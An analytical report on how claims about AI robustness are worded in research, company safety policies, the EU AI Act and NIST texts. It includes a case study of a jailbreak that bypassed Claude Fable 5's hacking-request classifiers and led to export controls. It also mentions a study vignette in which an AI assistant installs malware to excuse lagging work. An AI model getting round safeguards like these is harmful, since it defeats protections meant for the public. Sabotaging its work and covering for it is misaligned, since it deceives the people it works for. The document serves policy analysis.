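In 2020 the researcher Tal Linzen wrote that when "current deep learning systems" are given data unlike their training data, "their behavior is unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". According to Bowman, Linzen supported this with a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who altered reading-comprehension questions in ways that fooled software but not people. The best system then scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions, and 39 and 50 on two altered sets. XLNet, a 2019 model, made roughly half as many errors on the altered sets, scoring 69 and 77, so the 2017 results were already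 out of date as evidence about "current" systems when Linzen cited them. A narrower claim that alterations reduced accuracy would have held up, because XLNet still scored 12 to 20 points lower on altered questions than on ordinary ones.

Another claim went out of date within about two months. In March 2025 Anthropic's safety policy described its basic safeguards, called ASL-2, as "appropriate for all of our current models", which implied that none of them needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Those are mainly meant to stop people using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. In May the company introduced ASL-3 safeguards for some models. The March statement was still true of the models it covered, but anyone who repeated it in June would have been wrong. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could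 "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low", though it had no strong argument that they were high either.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which lasted from 1999 until October 2026, was a negative claim about every possible method for solving 3-SAT, including methods nobody had invented. It was proposed only as a hypothesis, but many researchers relied on it.

These three examples can't show how often negative claims fail, because they aren't a random sample. Some negative claims have remained true. In 2024 NIST warned that developers had "no foolproof defense" against people who deliberately confuse AI systems or corrupt their training data. In July 2026 Rescorla wrote that models may misbehave with or without an attacker, and that "it is not presently known how to eliminate this risk entirely". Researchers still have no general defence against the kind of small alteration that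 fooled neural networks in 2013.

NIST's claim still holds partly because "foolproof" is such a high standard. A defence that stops 9,999 attacks out of 10,000 isn't foolproof, so the claim remained true even as the best-protected models became much harder to break. The claim also has to be about a system's behaviour as a whole, because a payment gate can enforce a single rule without exception.

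A RAND report quoted by Anthropic describes the level of security needed to protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". This negative claim is also well worded, because readers can tell which attackers it covers and, from "currently", that they should check whether it is still true.

### "This system never fails"

The claim that an AI system will always respond reliably also depends on several premises. A clean test record would have to rule out failures, but it can only limit how common they are likely to be. The system would have to be used in the same conditions as in the test and stay unchanged, whereas the software in Waymo's cars changes. There would also have to be nobody adapting attacks to the system's defences.

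Companies may imply more confidence in their AI than they can justify, even though they rarely write that it never fails. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". The phrase "will keep" predicts success without giving a probability.

In April 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a critique of such wording by Collman and colleagues. The three authors, who speak for themselves rather than the institute, examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and edited some of the sentences to include the missing uncertainty. They put "we believe" before Anthropic's statement that its ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate, and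 changed Google DeepMind's reference to models that "pose risks of severe harm" to models that "we assess to pose" such risks. Without these words, readers may mistake a company's test results for established facts about its models.

Collman and colleagues' main objection is that none of the AI companies' frameworks provides for estimating the chance that tests miss a dangerous ability, or the total risk that remains after all precautions. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't understand the risk well enough. In the same policy, it committed to making "a compelling case" that no threat it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues point out that poor understanding of a danger is not evidence that the danger is small. They compare AI companies unfavourably with NASA, which often publishes numerical estimates of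 the chance of catastrophic failure.

The criticism of the wording is fair, and a company would lose nothing by adding "we believe". Giving a number is harder, because any estimate of the risk from dangers that nobody has thought of would be largely guesswork, and a precise figure might create the false confidence that the critics want to avoid. The critics reply that good engineering requires a number, even if it is a guess, provided the company updates it.

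Some of Collman and colleagues' claims are also too strong. They wrote that protections against jailbreaks tend to "crumple within days or minutes" of release, and saw "no principled reason to expect this to change". By July 2026, FAR.AI had failed to find a universal jailbreak for two leading models with its toolkit. The models may still be breakable, but breaking them now takes more effort. Collman and colleagues also warn that protecting 99% of the points where an attacker might strike could stop only 1% of attacks. That is possible if attackers can easily find the unprotected 1%, but much less likely if each attempt is expensive or gets the attacker's account closed.

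None of the five companies seems to have answered the critique directly. The closest to a reply is Anthropic's February 2026 explanation of Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic admitted that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" and that the science of testing models could not provide "dispositive answers". It promised reports on the overall level of risk every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps both commitments.

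These changes answer part of the criticism by making the company more honest about its uncertainty, but it also weakened some of its promises. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined the safeguards required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. The new one adds a list of safety targets that Anthropic describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

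### How readers understand "AI systems fail"

"AI systems fail in rare situations" is what linguists call a generic, a claim about a group without a word such as "all", "most" or "some". People accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" as true, although most mosquitoes don't carry it. But in experiments with invented animals, people who read that "lorches have purple feathers" assumed that nearly all lorches did. They also judged the sentence true when told that only 10% or 30% of lorches had purple feathers. A writer may therefore think a generic is justified after seeing a few failures, while readers conclude that nearly every system fails.

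Danger may make people more willing to accept a generic statement. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) confirmed this in three experiments, reported in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the effect.

To test how readers interpret generic statements about research, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 findings from medicine and psychology to 432 people and two chatbots. Each finding appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense ("statins reduced the risk"), or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". On a five-point scale of how widely the finding applied, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower.

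People without a postgraduate degree rated the generics as applying more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, by about 0.3 and 0.5 points respectively. The study didn't include claims about AI, but the same mismatch could easily occur with such claims. An engineer might write "AI systems fail in snow" and mean the three systems in a test, while a minister reads it as a statement about all AI systems.

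Even careful wording can be lost in a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the original texts. Three of the ten models tested, including ChatGPT-4o, stated the findings more broadly than the originals did in 26% to 73% of cases, even when asked for accuracy. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

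A single failure can lead people to generalise, much as a generic statement can. For *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung ran 13 studies in which they told 3,724 participants about mistakes by government algorithms or government employees. Participants generalised from one algorithm to another more than from one employee to another, because they saw algorithms as more alike. Longoni and colleagues doubt that algorithms really are more alike, since agencies build some themselves and buy others from different suppliers.

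Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, found a related effect on moral judgements. In one experiment, participants read about an assistant called Ezal who deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind at work. They thought worse of AIs in general if Ezal was an AI, but not of humans if Ezal was human. In an earlier experiment, the researchers asked only about chatbot assistants or human assistants as a group, and found no significant difference between the two. The double standard may therefore depend on how broadly people define the group.

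Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes research showing that people infer too much when AI fails at something humans find easy or succeeds at something humans find hard. A chatbot that miscounts the mugs in a picture may still be good at checking contracts.

Sometimes, though, one AI failure is strong evidence about others. Cars that run the same software share its faults, and different models sometimes fail the same question or are vulnerable to the same attack. How far a failure generalises depends on what the systems have in common, such as their software, training data or safeguards, and a claim about "AI systems" leaves these out.

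### "Cannot" and "must not"

A claim can also have so many qualifications that nobody can act on it. One participant in Peters and colleagues' study complained that a conclusion with "might" in it "doesn't need any study at all".

Lobbyists can also exploit qualifications. Whenever a regulator documents a failure, the company can reply that a newer version has fixed it. Anthropic found that laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available before the results arrive. If only evidence about the latest model counted, regulators might never have enough to act on.

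Caution is another reason to prefer firm language. If a system controls a dangerous machine, trusting it too much could kill someone, while trusting it too little may only waste time. Someone who writes "AI cannot be trusted with this" may be choosing to err on the side of too little trust. According to Rescorla, the best current practice with AI agents is to assume that the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do.

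These are good arguments for firm rules, but a firm rule doesn't require an absolute claim about AI. "A hospital must not let an AI system change a drug dose without a pharmacist's approval" doesn't imply that AI always gets doses wrong. The rule can make sense even if the system is right 999 times in 1,000. Suppose skipping the pharmacist saves $5 per change, and an error the pharmacist would have caught costs $50,000. Over 1,000 changes, the hospital would save $5,000 and lose $50,000.

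A rule can also address the lobbyist's reply by requiring the company to prove, before anyone uses a new version, that the version fixed the problem. Uncertainty does not have to make rules weaker either. Anthropic has introduced stricter safeguards as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Exaggerating the limits of AI to support a rule can backfire. Bowman warns that people who see a system working well for them will stop believing critics who said it couldn't. They may then ignore the same critics' accurate warnings about harm to others, such as bias in a program that screens job applicants. A ban justified by "AI cannot do this" also loses its stated reason once a system does it, even if the error rate is still far too high.

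A qualified claim can still be specific. "The system misread 20 of 100 snow-covered signs in March 2026" is narrower than "AI fails in snow", but it gives a regulator more to act on. In Peters and colleagues' experiment, hedged findings were less credible than generics, while past-tense findings were slightly more credible. That difference was only 0.05 points on the five-point scale, so using the past tense won't persuade many doubters.

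### Absolute claims that hold up

Some absolute claims are true by definition. In 2020 Bender and Koller argued that training a system only on the form of language "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". Bowman accepts this if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it, since such a system never encounters that world. But under this definition, a program that learned only from text would translate "without meaning" even if every translation were perfect. A buyer therefore can't use the claim to predict how many mistakes the program will make, although later papers have cited it as if this were possible.

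Some absolute claims about AI can be proved for a limited case. For example, certificates can guarantee that no alteration below a certain size will change a classifier's answer. Other proofs show that some tasks are impossible for every AI system. Suppose snow covers a stop sign and a speed-limit sign so completely that their photographs are identical. A program that has only the photograph must answer "stop" with the same probability, q, for both signs. It is then right about the stop sign with probability q and about the speed-limit sign with probability at most 1 − q. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the program will be wrong about at least one of the signs at least half the time. No future model can do better from the photograph alone, but a car with an accurate map of stop signs could get both right.

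## How laws, standards and official decisions word claims about AI robustness

Laws and standards set duties or describe good practice, and seldom state whether AI is robust. How much they require depends on words such as "appropriate", "possible" and "yet". Official decisions about a single product can be even vaguer. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two AI models after researchers found a way past the safeguards of one of them. It did not say publicly how strong those safeguards had to be.

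### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its main technical duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle.

Article 15 treats accidents and attacks differently. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and the Act lists backup systems and fail-safe plans as possible measures. Against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what a system does, systems "shall be resilient", with no "as possible". One successful attack probably wouldn't prove a breach, even though that wording alone could mean that every attack has to fail. This is because Article 15 also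 requires security measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and Article 8 requires makers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A regulator would have a stronger case if the maker had left out a defence that competent engineers already used.

The Act sets no maximum failure rate or attack success rate, but Article 13 requires the maker of a high-risk system to state in its instructions the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it was tested for, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change them. For example, the developers of the eye-screening model that did badly in a clinic would have to warn buyers that they had tested it mostly on people with eye disease. Such a warning is close to a qualified claim, and the law requires it even where the maker's advertising is vague.

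Chatbot models fall under other articles unless someone builds them into a high-risk system. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out and document adversarial testing, again with no pass mark.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 15 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Many older guides give only the original dates, so the latest amended text of the Act is a more reliable source for contracts and policy papers.

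### NIST's framework, statement and taxonomy

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary and describes results that an organisation should aim for. One is that a system "is demonstrated to be safe", with its remaining risk inside the organisation's tolerance, and that it can "fail safely" when it operates beyond its knowledge limits. NIST leaves the tolerance to the organisation, so "demonstrated to be safe" does not specify a failure rate. A company that accepts one failure in 1,000 uses and a company that accepts one in a million can both follow the framework.

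In January 2024 NIST announced its first full taxonomy of attacks on AI with a warning that people still quote. The summary at the top of the announcement reads "No foolproof method exists as yet", and "as yet" appears again further down. The opening paragraph leaves it out, so "there's no foolproof defense" can look like a permanent fact when quoted alone. Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who later tried to prove that no finite set of guardrails can ever be enough, was more careful in the announcement, saying that available defences "currently lack robust assurances that they fully mitigate the risks". That is a claim about missing evidence, and a defence could work well without such an assurance.

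The announcement attributes the lack of a foolproof method to the size of training data sets, which are too large for people to check. This explains how an attacker can slip corrupted examples into the data, but it does little to explain why stickers can fool a trained sign-reading system when nobody has tampered with its training data. NIST also warned that anyone who denies the unsolved problems is "selling snake oil". That is a fair description of a company that promises perfect security, but not of one that reports a measured attack success rate.

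In the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues repeat the warning in different words, writing that AI technologies "remain vulnerable to attacks that can cause spectacular failures". "Can" means only that such failures are possible, so the sentence would still be true if they became 1,000 times rarer. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends on the application, and they state that the document creates no legal requirement.

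These texts also use the word "robustness" for different things.

| Text | What "robustness" covers | Where attacks mainly belong |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Errors, faults and inconsistencies | "Cybersecurity" |
| NIST framework, 2023 | Steady performance in varied circumstances | "Secure and resilient" |
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Withstanding attacks on security and privacy | "Robustness" |

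A supplier could therefore call a product robust in Article 15's sense because it copes with broken sensors, while a buyer who has read NIST's taxonomy expects it to resist hackers. The taxonomy takes its concept of robustness from NIST's framework, but the two documents differ on whether robustness includes resisting attacks.

Unlike NIST, which describes a gap, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than 100 experts, describes a trend. Attackers now find it harder to get harmful output from models, but users can still sometimes succeed, for instance by rewording their requests. The experts also conclude that current techniques make ordinary failures less common, though not rare enough for many high-stakes uses. The words "still sometimes" and "many" allow for well-protected models and for uses where today's failure rates are acceptable. The report appeared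 in February 2026, before every model in FAR.AI's cost comparison except perhaps the oldest, so a writer who repeats its findings should include the date.

None of these texts supports the unqualified claim "AI systems cannot respond reliably to rare events or deliberate attacks". NIST's 2024 statement comes closest, but it is only about foolproof defences against attacks.

### What commenters asked NIST to change

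NIST invited public comments while it wrote the framework, and several groups worried that organisations would focus on common, minor harms and neglect rare, severe ones.

Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Brown (2021) wanted NIST to cover effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact", including "catastrophic or even existential risks" (existential risks threaten humanity's survival). One example was a safety failure in self-driving cars under conditions that developers find hard to anticipate in training. With enough cars on the road, the failure might occur at "a low, but unacceptable, frequency". Rare events are routine for Waymo's fleet for the same reason.

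NIST's December 2021 concept paper repeated Brown's description of these effects almost word for word, but NIST replaced "catastrophic or even existential risks" with "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks". The new phrase included expensive failures that kill nobody and left out human extinction.

The first full draft, from March 2022, omitted the passage. In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) asked NIST to restore it, on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit in Oxford. They pointed out that an older NIST guide to risk assessment already included "catastrophic adverse effects" on its scale, so the idea was not new to the agency. They also feared that organisations would treat considering unlikely disasters as a formality, and recommended internal audits to check whether the framework was changing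 anything.

The wording of NIST's AI framework can matter even though the framework is voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) says that courts and insurers may expect companies to follow the framework as part of taking due care. If they do, a company can more easily ignore a risk that NIST leaves out.

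On attacks, the first draft mentioned only "unexpected or adversarial use of the model or data". Schuett and Anderljung wanted a separate category for misuse and abuse. They define an accident as unintentional, misuse as deliberate harm by an authorised user, and abuse as deliberate harm by someone without authorisation. A separate category might help because a system can be accurate, steady and secure and still be used to cause harm, as in their example of someone using a drug-discovery system to find new poisons.

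In *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed exact changes to the second draft. The table compares some of their requests with the framework that NIST published four months later.

| Second draft | Request | Published framework |
|---|---|---|
| "unexpected or adversarial use" | Add "(or abuse/misuse)" | Adds "(or abuse or misuse)" |
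| "Deployed product is demonstrated to be safe" | "The product to be deployed" | "The AI system to be deployed" |
| Plan responses to "the most significant risks" | Cover all "identified risks" | Covers risks "deemed high priority" |
| Stop development where "catastrophic risks are present" | Keep this | Keeps it, slightly reworded |

The wording in the second row affects when the evidence has to exist. A company could satisfy "deployed product" by releasing a system and testing it on the public, whereas a "system to be deployed" needs evidence before release. The third row matters most for rare events. An unlikely failure can easily be left off a list of the most significant risks, and Barrett and colleagues argued that some lesser risks are worth fixing anyway because fixing them is cheap. NIST did not accept that change, although the published framework does call for organisations to document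 risks that they will not or cannot measure.

NIST also did not create a separate category for misuse, or restore the emphasis on unlikely disasters that Brown had asked for. The published summary says AI risks may be "high- or low-probability", which mentions rare events but gives them no priority. Brown had also asked NIST to develop the idea that a system should recognise cases it was not designed for, and the published line about failing safely beyond "knowledge limits" partly does this. NIST received many comments, so a match between a request and the final text doesn't prove that one commenter caused the change.

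### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

The framework's wording took about 18 months to settle. The US government's decision about Claude Fable 5 took days.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners for defensive work. It made Fable 5 generally available with extra safeguards, including classifiers that block hacking requests. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called Fable 5 a model "we've made safe for general use". On its own, that phrase is unqualified, though the company says it also warned at the launch that jailbreaks were likely.

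Amazon researchers soon found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two versions of what happened on Friday 12 June. An official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no details.

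Shortly before 5:30 p.m., a letter arrived from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government had never before extended export controls to AI models or access to them.

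### The government's account

News reports describe the reasoning in Lutnick's letter differently. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that the letter gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The reports can both be right, because a letter can name the danger that a law covers without giving evidence that a particular product creates it.

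The White House adviser David Sacks gave a fuller explanation on X the next day. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* adds that, according to Sacks, the jailbreak affected the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos 5. If so, the government had reason to act quickly, because anyone in the world could sign up for Fable 5. Sacks said the administration had imposed the controls "reluctantly" and would lift them once Anthropic fixed the problem.

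A senior official was harsher and blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", as reported by Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government does not seem to have published its evidence for either statement. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

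### Anthropic's account

Anthropic replied on the evening of the order with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find without any bypass. Anthropic objected that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if regulators treated every company the same way.

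Anthropic's claims about its safeguards were mostly careful. It said that no tester had "yet" found a universal jailbreak after thousands of hours of attempts, and that someone probably would eventually. On 12 June it said it suspected that perfect resistance was "not currently possible for any model provider". On 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said it was "probably impossible" to make any model "fully robust (that is, impervious) to jailbreaks". The first of these two statements is about current technology, while the second has no date and seems to cover future models as well, so tests on current models can support only the first.

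The second post also reported that eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious part of the demonstration, in which Fable 5 had shown how to exploit one vulnerability. Neither post mentions the refusal that Sacks described.

### Outside experts

Anthropic gave a copy of the Amazon research to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that the behaviour described in the Amazon research was ordinary defensive work and should never have led to export controls. Moussouris also argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only make the model worse for defenders.

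Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a classifier that it said blocked nearly all uses of the technique, so "cannot" was too strong. The warning about defenders was better supported, since Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

Many other specialists agreed that the controls were a mistake. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led an open letter that gained more than 100 supporters, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that the signers described models of this class as "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". They noted that the government had not restricted a comparable OpenAI product. The signers use such models daily,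 so their view of what rival models can do deserves weight. But Moussouris seemed to be the only outsider who had read the research, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of what the bypass could do.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours closer scrutiny of AI, told CyberScoop that export restrictions on advanced models might sometimes be justified, but only under "clear rules and consistent standards". He also questioned whether hostility towards Anthropic had influenced the decision.

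### How the controls ended

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before it cleared Fable 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for "certain trusted partners". Mythos 5 is the version with fewer built-in safeguards, so "safeguards" probably meant control over who could use it.

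On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The decision followed an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions after Anthropic* (2026). Diversion means that a product reaches users the law is meant to exclude. "Now" implies that the risk had fallen, but several things had changed since 12 June. Anthropic had added the classifier, government researchers had tested the safeguards, and the company had made promises about future models.

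Those promises were to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for its models, and to report malicious activity. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. None of the published quotations specifies a level of jailbreak resistance that would have prevented the order or justified lifting it. Anthropic reported that the government's testers found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but this praise is secondhand and includes no measurement.

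### Any bypass, a universal bypass or added risk

The two sides disagreed partly about facts and partly about what should count as a failure. At least three standards were in play.

| Standard | Fable 5 in June 2026 | Main weakness of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass of any kind | Failed | Nearly every protected model fails, while an unprotected one passes |
| No universal bypass | None found | A narrow bypass may still unlock something very dangerous |
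| No added risk compared with other available models | Probably met, on Anthropic's evidence | The result depends on the comparison and changes as other models improve |

Sacks's demand to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model came close to the first standard. That standard is simple, and a government that waits for proof of serious harm may act too late. But no current chatbot could meet it for long, because with hundreds of millions of users, someone would soon find even a very rare bypass.

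The standard also penalises developers for being cautious. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Someone who tricks the model into answering one of those requests has bypassed a safeguard, even though a rival model might answer the same request without any trick. A developer could meet the standard by removing the safety margin, or by having no safeguards at all.

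Anthropic's defence relied heavily on the second standard, the absence of a universal jailbreak. This is sensible to measure because a universal jailbreak gives an attacker many dangerous abilities at once. But a narrow jailbreak that helped someone attack power stations would be far worse than a universal jailbreak of a model that knows little about hacking. Anthropic's own categories allow for such differences in severity. On 30 June it divided jailbreaks into universal ones, narrow harmful ones, and minor ones that reach only into the safety margin. It placed everything reported by then in the minor group, including a bypass it had called "narrow" two and a half weeks earlier. The new label is more favourable to Anthropic and depends on the company's judgement of where harm begins.

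The third standard, added risk, is whether releasing the model lets an attacker do more harm than before, which is what most people care about. On this standard, the evidence on Fable 5 favours Anthropic but is incomplete. Even Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the demonstration, so it must have been fairly easy, and it reveals little about what the same bypass could have achieved on a target too hard for Haiku 4.5. To find out, testers would have to use the bypass on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but its post includes no results from harder tasks.

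A standard that compares new models with existing ones can also weaken over time. Suppose regulators allow any new model that adds no more than 10% to what attackers can already do. After eight releases, each adding the full 10%, attackers could do more than twice as much (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), even though every release met the standard. Regulators could prevent this by comparing new models with a fixed list of older ones, but the list would eventually block models that add nothing to what people can download for free.

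Export law concerns who receives a product. A jailbreak is relevant because it could turn a product sold worldwide into one that the government wants only trusted partners to have. This makes the order easier to understand, but it also means that Anthropic and the government could agree on how narrow the bypass was and still disagree about the controls.

After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Because the scale covers added risk as well as breadth, a regulator could use it to treat a narrow but dangerous jailbreak as serious. The first published version did not specify how to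 combine the four scores or what total should lead to a recall. The companies writing the scale would also be subject to it, so governments have reason to set those thresholds themselves.

Minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. If those standards cover jailbreaks and ask only for "appropriate" safeguards, a company in Anthropic's position would again be unable to tell in advance whether a bypass like the one in June could lead to its product being taken off the market.

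## How to write claims about AI that stay accurate

A drafter can usually make a sentence both clear and durable by adding the details that an absolute claim leaves out. A rule that asks for "appropriate" safeguards won't go out of date, but a company can't tell from it which jailbreaks will lead to a recall. "AI cannot resist attacks" is much clearer, but one well-defended system could make it false.

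### Eight details to add

| Detail | Question for the drafter | What readers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Class of system | Which products, versions or designs? | They may blame a car for a chatbot's failures |
| Date | When was this true? | They can't tell whether newer systems have overtaken it |
| Conditions | Where and how do people use the system? | They may expect Arizona results in Norway |
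| Measure | What counts as a failure, and out of how many uses? | "Reliable" could mean one error in ten or one in a billion |
| Comparison | Better or worse than what? | They can't judge whether to replace what they have |
| Attacker's resources | What can the attacker know, try and spend? | A $58 jailbreak looks the same as a $14,000 one |
| Evidence | Who tested the system, and on how many cases? | No failures in ten tests looks like none in 10,000 |
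| Confidence | How sure is the writer, and why? | A guess looks like a measurement |

The drafter should check whether the sentence makes more than one claim before filling in the details. "AI systems cannot respond reliably to rare events or deliberate attacks" makes at least two, one about rare events and one about attacks, and they need different evidence. Years of road tests may show how well a self-driving car handles flooded streets without showing how long a specialist would need to fool its cameras.

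The last step is to write down a finding that would make the new sentence false. If the drafter can't think of one, the sentence is probably too vague to be useful. Brown and Khlaaf, two engineers at the security company Trail of Bits, gave the White House similar advice in 2023. They wrote in *Trail of Bits's Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI* that a claim should be precise enough for evidence to refute it, and that it may be true only within a stated scope.

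They didn't always follow this advice themselves. In the same document they called ChatGPT and similar models "ultimately poorly suited for vulnerability discovery", meaning the search for security flaws in software. By July 2026, Rescorla was describing AI models as "very effective" at the same task. The evidence that Brown and Khlaaf gave would have supported a narrower sentence:

> In 2023, large language models did no better than guessing when testers asked them to find security flaws in programs that were not available or discussed online.

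This version gives the class of system, the date, the conditions and a comparison. It would stay true however good later models became.

### What a short text can leave out

Few headlines or one-page briefings have room for all eight details. Suppose a longer report on the sign reader contains this invented result:

> In northern Norway in March 2026, version 4 of the sign reader misread 20 of 100 snow-covered signs. Human drivers misread 3 of the same signs. The manufacturer chose the signs, so we have only medium confidence that ordinary winter driving would give similar results.

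A headline could read "Version 4 misread a fifth of snow-covered signs in March 2026". This keeps the class of system, the date, the main condition and the measure, but leaves out the comparison with human drivers and the number of signs. Without the comparison, readers can't tell whether the signs were hard for everyone. The number of signs matters because if the system misread 20 of 100, its true error rate is probably between 13% and 29%, but if it misread two of ten, the rate could be from about 3% to 56%.

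The comparison is often the easiest detail to drop, unless the sentence calls something "better" or "safer". A claim about accidents doesn't need to state an attacker's resources. The evidence and the reasons for the writer's confidence can go in a note. The date should stay in the sentence, even if the document's cover has one, because other writers will quote the sentence without the cover.

### Words for likelihood and confidence

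Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have also had to make uncertain claims that are still useful to governments, and both groups have official scales that match words to probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, sets out its scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published the US intelligence scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015).

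| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

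An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% at NATO. A writer who uses one of these terms should name the scale or give the numbers.

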